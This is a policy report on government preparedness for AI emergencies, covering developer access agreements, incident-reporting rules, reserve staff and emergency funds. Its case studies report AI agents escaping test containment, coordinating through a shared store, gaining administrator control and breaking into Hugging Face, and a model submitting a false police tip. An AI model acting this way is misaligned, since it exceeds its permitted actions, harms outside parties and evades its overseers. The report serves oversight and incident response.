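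Officials completed the detailed framework in August but have not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers emergencies. The order itself covers the weeks before a release. Testing in that period is useful preparation, because testers who have already spent a month with a model know how it normally behaves and can recognise a change more quickly. But a right to test a model before release does not get anyone a copy of its logs at short notice in an emergency after release.

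The order also doesn't cover models that a developer never plans to release. OpenAI's technical report describes the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as internal-only, so the 30-day window would never have opened for that model.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. The Commission must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and a developer that supplies wrong or misleading information risks a fine. If the information is not enough, the Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate the model under Article 92. The Act lets the Commission choose the deadline for each request, so it could set a very short one in an emergency, but a company that had never rehearsed such a request might have trouble meeting it.

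Six American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) made further voluntary safety commitments to the White House in an accord signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed that by the end of the year they would hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor who already has access to a company's offices and systems could still be useful in an emergency, if the contract lets officials call on them.

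### What an emergency agreement should contain

**Contacts and deadlines.** Each side needs a duty officer whom the other can reach at any hour, with a named deputy. In June, officials were trying to reach Anthropic's chief executive, but a duty engineer who could answer technical questions and freeze records would have been more useful. Under a reasonable timetable, the company might put an engineer on the phone within an hour, preserve the relevant logs within two and connect the government's testers within six.

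These times matter because verification often involves negotiating access. If arranging access took half of the 48 hours of verification in the earlier 200-hour example, agreeing on it in advance would save 24 hours, or 12% of the total.

**Depth of access.** Officials need different kinds of access for different emergencies, and the deeper kinds carry more risk.

| Access | What officials can learn | Main drawback |
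|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Whether a reported fault or jailbreak works | They cannot see what other users or agents have done |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | A careless test can harm outsiders |
| Logs and transcripts | What the model did, when and to whom | They may contain customers' private data |
| Weights | How the model works internally, and what retraining could make it do | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |

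The ordinary interface would have been enough to check Amazon's jailbreak in June, but it would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, where the evidence was in the records of OpenAI's test systems. An agreement should therefore give officials logs early, starting with those of the suspect accounts or agents so that officials do not have to read everyone's conversations. If officials need access to weights, it is usually safest for government specialists to work on the developer's premises. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could target federal systems holding sensitive details of many models.

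**Liability.** The agreement needs to settle who pays for harm done during a test. In an AISI hacking exercise with Mythos 5, testers used a version without the usual safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, which was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own account on 4 August and no longer allows internet access as standard.

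A victim of such a test could blame the institute for connecting the model to the internet or the developer for building a model that ignored the limits of its task. In an emergency, lawyers on both sides would want to settle who was liable before the test began. The simplest rule would make whoever controls the test environment responsible for containing the model and require the developer to disclose any dangerous behaviour it already knows about. The government could compensate victims first and recover the money later. The AstraZeneca contracts are a precedent. Under them, governments took on much of the liability for side effects so that the company would supply a vaccine developed in months.

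Officials should keep what developers share confidential, because developers will share little if their trade secrets might leak, and attackers could exploit a description of an unfixed flaw. But officials must be free to warn victims without asking the developer's permission. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents got into four accounts on four publicly available services, according to Fortune (2026), and the company promised to notify the owners itself. A developer might not know who all the victims are during an emergency, and it has some reason to phrase the warning gently.

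An agreement should name the foreign institutes that will receive warnings and test results, and specify which results they may see. It should also require the developer to tell AISI immediately if another government asks it to withhold a model. AISI could not stop the US government from making such a request, but it could have a fallback ready, such as access to CAISI's test results or a copy of the model already running on British servers. American officials might object to a copy on British servers, so Britain would need to agree this with them as well as with the developer.

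The agreement should set out what happens in the hour after a developer refuses a request. The duty officer could take the dispute to the chief executive and a minister, who would have a short fixed time to resolve it. If they failed, officials would use whatever legal power they have, up to a halt order where one exists. A body without such a power could still make refusal costly if the developer has signed a binding contract. For example, the government could suspend its own purchases from the company or charge a fixed sum for each hour of delay. The hourly charge would be easy to calculate, as AstraZeneca's penalty per missing dose was.

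### How soon developers must report

An access agreement is useful only once someone knows there is an emergency. Three sets of rules specify when a developer must report one.

| Rules | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
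| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires reports "without undue delay". In California, developers send the 24-hour report to an authority that can act on the danger, such as the police, and the slower report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

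New York's deadline looks stricter than California's for most incidents but looser for the worst ones. How each law defines an incident may matter more than the deadlines. California's law mostly covers incidents in which someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophe has occurred. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

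All three clocks start when the developer knows something. None sets a limit on how long it may take to find out.

### Three cases from 2026

The table gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police, and the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in widely used cryptography.

| | Hugging Face attack | False police tip | Cryptographic weaknesses |
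|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 July | None; the flaws had always existed |
| Discovery | By Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | Some time before 7 October | "In recent months" |
| Notice to government | By Hugging Face, to law enforcement by 16 July | To the police on 7 October | Before 2 December |
| Public disclosure | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July | 9 October | By the NSA on 2 December, by the companies on 5 December |

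In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company did not know whose system it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's report gives a more complicated account of the discovery than the summary on the ai-monitor blog. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools flagged odd activity in its research systems. Investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Its account of the initial response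 mentions lawyers, CrowdStrike and the affected businesses, but no government agency.

Once OpenAI knew of its part in the Hugging Face incident, it made a public statement sooner than New York's law or the EU code would have required a report. Counting from 20 July, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July and the EU code's five-day deadline on 25 July. But OpenAI had taken nine days after the first break-in to discover its involvement, and cutting a reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 would not have shortened that delay.

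The rules may also not all have applied. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI could have argued that California's law required no report. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident better, but the model that did most of the damage was not on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but it played a smaller part.

On 18 July Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, had a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model used it to send a false tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled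 out submitting forms.

The police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never passed to investigators. Two days later, Anthropic published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others involving federal, state and local government websites. The company said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

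The Associated Press does not say when Anthropic discovered the tip. Without that date, nobody could tell whether a company in this position had met a 72-hour deadline, because Anthropic might have spent nearly all of the 81 days searching or nearly all of them deliberating. Agreements should require developers to record when an employee or automated monitor first noticed a problem and to include that time in the report.

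None of the three sets of rules would have required anyone to report the tip, which did almost no harm. The government was also the victim, and a better-written false tip might have wasted days of a detective's time. Other government sites may have received something similar from other developers' models without officials realizing it.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the findings prompted the NSA's warning on 2 December. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

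Voluntary notice worked well here because it let the government prepare a warning and prompted defenders to upgrade before any attacker had a published method to copy. No incident law would have required the companies to report the discovery, because a model that finds a flaw in encryption has not yet harmed anyone. An access agreement should therefore cover dangerous discoveries as well as failures.

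The public announcement went less well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) traces a week of confusing messages. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday the NSA, backed by eight technology companies, called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said separately that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The companies and the government did not coordinate their statements until Saturday. An agreement made in advance could have named the people who would approve a joint statement and required the first warning to say what was not affected.

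It is also the easiest case for voluntary reporting, because the flaws were in other people's mathematics. The companies lost little by reporting them and gained some credit for finding them. They have also withheld the dates, so outsiders cannot check whether they reported the flaws "promptly".

### Near misses

OpenAI had several warnings before the July attack. Agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared software store in May, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board and a route into other systems, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and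 fixed the flaws they knew about. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out.

These warnings came 46, 14 and six days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Under a duty to report containment failures within 24 hours, counted from 5 July, officials would have received a report by 6 July, before the tests restarted. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, when agents were already back on the internet. A shorter deadline can therefore make a big difference, but only if the duty covers near misses.

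Officials might not have acted on the report. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages, and an outsider might have missed it too. Still, an official with a checklist could have asked whether anyone had reviewed the earlier alerts together and who had approved the restart. A warning to other developers might also have helped. Anthropic later found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. One dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

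The main objection to near-miss reporting is that if developers sent officials every automated flag, a small institute would struggle to find the important ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding the January case. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

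A narrow list of reportable events would avoid most of this. It might include an agent reaching a network it was supposed to be blocked from, gaining administrator rights without permission, interfering with monitoring, or acting on an outsider's system. OpenAI's warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July and the false police tip would all have qualified, but ordinary programming mistakes would not. Developers could send the minor cases in a monthly batch.

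Staff also need a reason to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report theirs to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. In an AI version, officials could promise not to use a prompt near-miss report to fine a developer unless the developer had acted deliberately. Anonymity would be harder because there are so few frontier developers that the details would often identify the company.

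The British government is still working out how near-miss reporting should operate. It should decide early whose knowledge of a near miss starts the reporting period. If only a senior executive's knowledge counts, the three warnings at OpenAI might never have started it.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

The best argument for voluntary access is that a willing developer will share things that legislators would not have thought to require. Anthropic gave AISI a version of its model without the cyber safeguards, and both companies brought the US government a discovery that no statute covered. Engineers who trust the official they are talking to may also pass on a suspicion before they can prove it. If what they say might become evidence in a prosecution, the company's lawyers will want to review it first, and officials may wait an extra day for a complete report when an earlier, incomplete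 one would have been useful.

Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up and can reach companies that a government has little power over. Britain cannot easily force an American developer to hand over an unreleased model, but it can offer good testers and intelligence about attackers.

The case for compelling developers to share access and incident reports is that they cooperate least when officials most need them to. A company that considered only money would report a fault if the expected loss from later exposure were greater than the expected loss from reporting it. If reporting would cost $50 million in lost business and an unreported fault had a 20% chance of coming out, exposure would have to cost the company more than $250 million before reporting paid.

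In the Hugging Face case q was close to one, because the victim had gone public and held much of the evidence. For the cryptographic weaknesses R was small or even negative. So neither case shows what a developer would do about a damaging fault that nobody else was likely to find. The police tip comes closer, since a spam filter had hidden the evidence and Anthropic reported it anyway. That is some evidence for trusting developers, although the tip was embarrassing rather than ruinous.

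California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation barely changes this sum, because it adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence when the chance of exposure is 20%. At the same chance of exposure, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would add $300 million for a company with annual turnover of $50 billion. Protection for prompt reports lowers R, on the other side of the comparison. Regular inspections raise q, which increases the expected cost of every penalty.

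Compulsion also protects honest developers. A company that reports a fault under a voluntary scheme may lose customers to a rival that stays silent about the same fault. The Congressional Research Service lists gaps in coverage among the weaknesses of Executive Order 14409, since a major developer can decline to take part. The developers that decline may well be the ones whose models officials most need to examine.

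A government can combine legal requirements with voluntary agreements, because the arguments for each mostly concern different things. The law should require what officials cannot do without: a contact who answers at any hour, preserved logs, prompt reports of serious incidents and near misses, and basic access to a model under suspicion. Developers could agree to go further, for example by sharing unreleased models or letting testers work in their offices. Officials should rarely use their power to compel developers, but having it would make developers less likely to refuse a request by phone.

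Britain has no such law yet, and a binding contract is the quickest substitute. The flu framework suggests how to get developers to sign one, because manufacturers accepted obligations in return for virus samples they needed. AI developers want government customers, early warnings about attackers, and tests that only people with access to secret information can run. A government could make all three conditional on accepting the emergency terms. This would work better for a large customer such as the United States than for Britain, and would hardly work at all on a developer that wants nothing from either government.

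## Reserve technical staff and emergency money

An access agreement can give officials a model's logs within hours, but skilled people still have to read them. Suppose checking a suspected incident takes 320 hours of work. A team of 20 working ordinary eight-hour days would finish 32 hours after starting, including 16 hours overnight when nobody works. With 20 people on duty at all times, the check would take 16 hours. Staffing every shift requires reserve staff and money that officials can spend immediately.

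### Why so few returning nurses reached the wards

In March 2020 Britain asked former health workers to return to work, and the nursing regulator opened a temporary register for nurses and midwives who had recently left the profession. An official review, NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020), followed their progress until early July.

| Stage | Nurses and midwives | Share of the previous stage |
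|---|---|---|
| Eligible to return | 73,000 | – |
| Joined the temporary register | 14,251 | 20% |
| Ready for work in England, with details sent to employers | 3,490 | 29% of the 11,834 with English addresses |
| Employed through the national scheme | 1,007 | 29% |

These figures leave out nurses who skipped the scheme and rang their local hospital. Across all health professions, NHS England's *Focus on recruitment* reported that 15,245 people had completed pre-employment checks and 2,140 were in work. The total in work had passed 4,000 by June 2021, when the scheme stopped making new placements, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*.

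A contractor, Capita, ran the checks centrally. An average of 26.5 days passed between a volunteer completing the survey and their details being sent to a hospital. The survey asked too little about skills and available shifts, so local staff had to screen people again. Nobody had sorted the volunteers by skill, and the scheme did not identify those with intensive-care experience when hospitals most needed them. Volunteers heard little while they waited, which the reviewers thought might have led some to give up.

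NHS England says the numbers were low because hospitals coped with the first wave and needed fewer returners than planned. Local managers disputed this and told the reviewers they would have employed more returners if they had known more about them. Lower demand probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain a 26-day wait in April 2020.

A second route worked much better. NHS Professionals, which supplies hospitals with temporary staff, had 7,153 people ready for work whom a particular hospital had already approved, typically because they used to work there. It deployed 4,866 of them (68%), and the whole group averaged about 19 shifts per person. Another 3,001 people were ready but unknown to any hospital, and they averaged about six. People who had just left a hospital may also have been keener and less rusty, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a reserve should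 tie each member to a team that already knows them.

The returners also had to make up for losses among the regular staff. By the end of April, English hospitals had added the equivalent of 5,215 full-time nurses and midwives since February, but extra sickness was keeping the equivalent of 8,909 off work. An AI incident is unlikely to make testers ill, but it would exhaust them, so a reserve that adds people only on the first day will be short of staff by the second week.

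The health service has since set up a standing reserve, whose members commit to between 20 and 32 days a year to keep up their skills. One early local pilot built a group of 85 active reservists. NHS England's *Norfolk and Waveney Health and Care Partnership* attributes this to regular communication and an empathetic approach.

### What a standing corps does differently

The US Epidemic Intelligence Service, founded in 1951, avoids most of these delays because its members are already at work. The CDC hires several dozen doctors, scientists and other health professionals each year for two-year posts, trains them for a few weeks, and assigns them to its own offices or to state and local health departments. They investigate ordinary outbreaks, such as food poisoning, and can leave for a new outbreak at short notice. Nobody has to check their qualifications or set up their pay during an emergency.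 The service has also produced thousands of former members who now work elsewhere in public health and know how an investigation runs.

A corps covers only the skills it recruits for. In January 2020 the CDC had its outbreak investigators but too few laboratory scientists working on its test kit. A corps is also easy to cut when there is no emergency. In October 2025 the US government sent dismissal notices to some of the outbreak investigators, then withdrew the notices within days.

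AI has no equivalent yet, but two existing schemes come close. The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission can then evaluate the model. The panel's members advise part-time alongside other jobs, and the Act does not make them an emergency workforce.

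The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aims to place about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Its corporate partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Executive Order 14409 required the federal personnel office to expand the program's routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members already work full time, so an agency that borrowed them in an emergency would take them from another agency. They would be more useful as reservists after they leave, because the government will have vetted them and they will know how to work in it.

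### Who works at AISI and CAISI now

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year by including a share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

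| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | At most about 28, if the whole $10 million went on experts |
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Advertised technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| Usual length of post | Often fixed-term, for example 24 months | Up to four years without a new competition |
| Other ways in | Secondments and consulting contracts | Guest researchers and staff borrowed from other agencies |

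The figure of 28 experts is an upper limit, based on IFP's estimate that a technical expert costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. The real number must be lower because the centre also pays for computing power and support staff.

Pay at the AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a technical allowance that can nearly double the basic civil service salary, according to its September advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. Pay for its most senior scientist is much higher. The June advertisement for that post, *Chief Research Officer*, offered £230,000 to £240,000, whereas the advertisement for the institute's head, *Director AISI*, offered at most £162,500. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent even though companies pay more, and warn it against overstretching those staff.

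British civil servants normally win their jobs in open competition. AISI persuaded the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, to approve whole classes of exceptions in advance. The institute can then fill specified types of role without open competition, provided it holds technical and behavioural interviews and reports each appointment. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that frontier AI experts expect to start work about a week after applying. Many of these posts are temporary. For example, AISI appointed a head of testing for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

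CAISI has a similar shortcut called "direct-hire authority", which lets its parent agency, NIST, skip the usual ranking of applicants in occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. NIST used it to fill the post advertised in *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), the source of the pay range in the table. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites guest researchers.

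CAISI's larger problem is leadership. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency is now also acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A reserve needs someone with settled authority to call it up, and it is not clear who that would be.

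### Building an AI reserve

The reserve should include people with skills the institute lacks or will need more of in a crisis. Machine-learning researchers alone would not be enough, because most of the work needs other expertise. An attack by AI agents calls for people who can search millions of log entries, trace a break-in across several companies' networks and find every copy of a running program. Biological misuse calls for biologists who can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker. If a faulty model is disrupting hospitals, the scarcest people will be engineers who know how hospitals connected it to their systems.

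AISI should put reservists through its current hiring process before a crisis. That process has up to six stages, including a technical assessment and a conversation with senior leaders, and it would be impractical to run for 70 people during an attack. The institute could also ask the Civil Service Commission in advance for a class approval that takes effect when it calls the reservists up.

Security clearance takes longest. The lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work, so some of the best candidates for the reserve could not see secret intelligence. The institute should therefore decide beforehand which tasks need clearance, such as matching an attack to a foreign intelligence service, and which don't, such as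 reproducing a jailbreak on a public model. Someone also has to renew clearances, or over time more people on the list will be unable to enter the building.

A reserve depends on employers releasing their staff, probably in the same week that they need them most. A bank will need its own security engineers if the same AI agents are attacking the bank. For military reservists, British law protects their jobs and lets their employers claim some of the cost of replacing them. The Coronavirus Act 2020 included a similar scheme for health volunteers, with a right to between two and four weeks' leave, but ministers never brought the scheme into force. An AI reserve could begin with contracts under which the employer promises to release staff within, say, 12 hours for up to two weeks, and the government pays their salaries. The contract should let an employer that is under attack keep its staff.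 Recruiting from many employers would limit how many reservists are lost when one of them does so.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in AI than in medicine, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer. The EU panel's experts must be independent of AI developers, which protects the credibility of its alerts but excludes many who know the systems best. A developer's employee should not judge whether the employer's model is safe, or judge a rival's model, since shutting down the rival's model would send customers to the employer. The same person could still help a hospital recover. The developer's engineers should take part openly as its representatives under the access agreement, and should not join the government's testing team.

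Former employees and academics can also have conflicts of interest, through shares, research grants or free computing credits. According to NIST, CAISI's recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. An emergency could be over in 30 days, so reservists should file when they join the reserve and update the form yearly. The duty officer can then see within minutes whom to leave out.

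The NHS reserve asks for at least twenty days of training a year, which would be a lot for a working engineer. Five days might be enough if they are spread over the year, because the tools change too quickly for a single annual course. Reservists should practise on the institute's real test systems and with its log formats. They also need to know what they will be asked to do. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended involving AI companies and experts in updating the federal playbooks for cyber incidents, and reservists should help with that work. The regular staff need some training too. Some returning nurses quit because their wards had not known they were returners and expected them to take on a full workload immediately.

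Once a year, the institute should call up the reserve without warning and count how many people answer within two hours, how many have their employer's consent within 12 hours, and how many can log in and start a real task. The last number matters most, and the institute can't get it from a list of names.

### How many names the list needs

An institute that wants 20 people on duty round the clock for two weeks needs a roster of 70, if each person works eight 12-hour shifts. That averages 48 hours a week, the normal legal limit in Britain. Each day needs 40 shifts, so 14 days need 560, and 560 / 8 = 70.

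The list must have more than 70 names, because some people will be ill, abroad or unable to leave their jobs. The number needed is 70 divided by the fraction of people who turn out. Using the British nursing figures for that fraction leads to three very different list sizes.

| Who is on the list | Turnout in 2020 | Names needed for 70 to come |
|---|---|---|
| People whom a particular hospital had already approved | 68% | 103 |
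| People ready for work whom the national scheme had offered to hospitals | 29% | About 240 |
| People who had only joined the register | 7% | About 1,000 |

These rates understate willingness, since some volunteers would have come if a hospital had asked. But an emergency planner cares how many people start work. Vetting and matching volunteers beforehand cuts the list by roughly nine-tenths.

A list of 103 would still fall short nearly half the time, because 70 is only the average turnout. If each member has an independent 68% chance of coming, the institute needs about 115 names to be 95% sure of getting 70. Small groups of specialists need a proportionally wider margin. Keeping two biologists on duty at all times takes seven on the roster, and the list would need 14 to be equally sure of getting seven.

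The list would have to grow to just over 150 names if a quarter of its members had to stand aside because of ties to the developer involved. AISI could shorten it by putting 30 of its own technical staff on the roster. It would then need 40 reservists, and a list of about 90 would be enough even if a quarter stood aside. CAISI could not spare 30 experts, so it would need a larger reserve than AISI despite its much smaller budget. At the same turnout and on the same shifts, the EU's panel of 60 could keep only 11 people on duty.

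Not everyone has to arrive on the first day. Two teams of 20 could alternate for four days before anyone had worked more than 48 hours, giving the other 30 time to travel and hand over their work. The break-ins at Hugging Face lasted three days, so in a similar case the first 40 people would do nearly all the work that could still limit the damage.

### Four emergency funds

Reservists need computing power and contractors as soon as they start, but new money can take months to arrive. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress took more than seven months to approve $1.1 billion. Such delays led governments to set money aside, though their rules for releasing it differ widely.

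| Fund | Size | Trigger | Time to first money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund | Up to $105 million for COVID-19 at first | The health secretary declares an emergency or finds that a serious one is about to occur | Officials authorised spending within about two weeks of the first US case |
| UK Contingencies Fund | About £10.6 billion, raised to about £266 billion in March 2020 | The Treasury agrees that a department's need is too urgent to wait for Parliament's vote | No fixed wait once the Treasury agrees |
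| World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility | $196 million for COVID-19 | Set numbers of deaths and countries, continued growth, and 12 weeks since the outbreak began | 118 days after the World Health Organization learned of the outbreak |
| US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | About $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security declares a significant incident | No spending in its first year |

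The World Bank's facility was the slowest because its trigger had to satisfy investors, who earned high interest on its bonds but would lose money in a pandemic. They wanted a trigger that nobody could manipulate, so the Bank used death counts and a statistical test of whether the outbreak was still growing. This made the payout predictable but ruled it out in the early weeks, when the money could have done the most good. On 27 April 2020 the Bank allocated the $196 million to 64 poor countries, an average of about $3 million each. The bonds had also paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018, because too few people died in any other country.

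The American health fund was much smaller than the pandemic required, but it did not have to be large because it only paid for early work while Congress drafted a bigger bill. That bill passed on 6 March and added $300 million to the fund. Officials could use the fund before declaring a public health emergency because the law let them act before an emergency happened.

Britain's Contingencies Fund lends to government departments, which repay it once Parliament has voted the money. The fund is normally capped at 2% of the previous year's approved spending. In March 2020 Parliament raised the cap to 50% in about two days, so money rarely limited the pandemic response. An AI safety institute would have to go through its parent department and then the Treasury, and it might struggle to explain at short notice why it needed £1 million of computing power.

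The cyber fund is the closest to what an AI body would need, and the law behind it is well designed in several respects. The Secretary may declare a significant incident when one has happened or is imminent and ordinary resources are likely to fall short, according to the policy site PolicyRisk. The U.S. Code allows the money to support private companies as well as federal, state and local bodies, and to be spent before a declaration on standby contracts with private incident responders.

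OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund*, which reproduces the White House budget office's instructions, shows that none of the first year's $19.95 million had been spent when the second year's money arrived. Those instructions also barred any spending until five business days after Homeland Security had submitted a plan for running the fund, so leaving the plan until an emergency would have delayed spending by a week. The 2026 instructions, also on OpenOMB, do not include this condition.

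Two other requirements would slow the fund down in an AI emergency. The Secretary cannot delegate the declaration and must consult the National Cyber Director before making it. The fund also covers only cyber incidents. An attack by AI agents would probably qualify, but a faulty model that gave hospitals wrong answers might not, because nobody would have broken into a computer system.

### What the money would buy

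A rough budget for a two-week emergency shows where the money would go. The prices are assumptions, chosen to be simple.

| Purchase | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1,000 AI chips at £3 an hour each | £1.0 million |
| Outside testers and investigators | 20 people on duty round the clock at £150 an hour | £1.0 million |
| Help for affected services | 30 temporary staff in each of 100 hospitals, at £250 a day | £10.5 million |
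| Total | | £12.5 million |

Computing power allows more thorough tests and lets investigators use AI models to search logs, so it is a poor place to save money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's July warning that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The institute already has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, so it may need a right to interrupt other users more than it needs cash. But it can't run a developer's private model on those machines without the weights. It would have to test such models on the developer's computers, and the access agreement should settle who pays.

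Help for affected services makes up more than four-fifths of the total and is also the least certain item. If 500 hospitals and clinics needed the same help, it would cost £52.5 million. Officials cannot estimate this cost well until they know which services depend on which models. It therefore makes sense to give the institute a small fund to investigate and to pay for the first days of repairs, and to leave larger bills to the Treasury's Contingencies Fund.

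### Why existing budgets are not enough

The £12.5 million in the example is about 19% of AISI's annual budget and more than CAISI's entire $10 million budget. AISI could find the money by cancelling research or grants, but it would have to choose which ones during the emergency.

Executive Order 14409 gave American agencies new duties but relies on existing appropriations to fund them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities that the order required it to set up. An agency that pays for new duties from its existing budget has little left for an emergency.

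CAISI may get more money. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, along with 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the request at $28 million. IFP calculates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A House committee approved his bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

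These requests are for everyday work, but a larger staff would also help in an emergency, because existing staff can switch tasks faster than a department can hire new people. For emergency money, IFP suggests a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It also suggests borrowing staff from other agencies as a stopgap. Using the fund or borrowing staff would depend on a senior official agreeing at the time.

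### Rules for an AI emergency fund

A £25 million fund would cover two emergencies like the one in the example before it needed refilling. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how often such emergencies happen. The fund should at least be large enough that responding to a false alarm wouldn't empty it, since officials who fear emptying it will hesitate to use it.

Officials should need less evidence to spend money than to halt a model, because needless testing wastes only the money spent on it. The duty officer could therefore release up to £1 million on a written suspicion, and the institute's director up to £5 million after telling the minister. Larger sums would need the minister's approval. All three officials should have named deputies with the same power, an arrangement the American cyber fund lacks. A trigger based on counted harm, like the World Bank's, could still serve as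 a backstop, releasing money automatically if nobody has acted.

Emergency money saves little time if officials must then spend a week choosing a supplier, so the institute should sign standby contracts with several security firms and cloud companies. The contracts should set prices and start times. The institute should also test whether a supplier can deliver, for example by ordering 100 chips on a Sunday. It should count two suppliers that rent from the same data centre as one.

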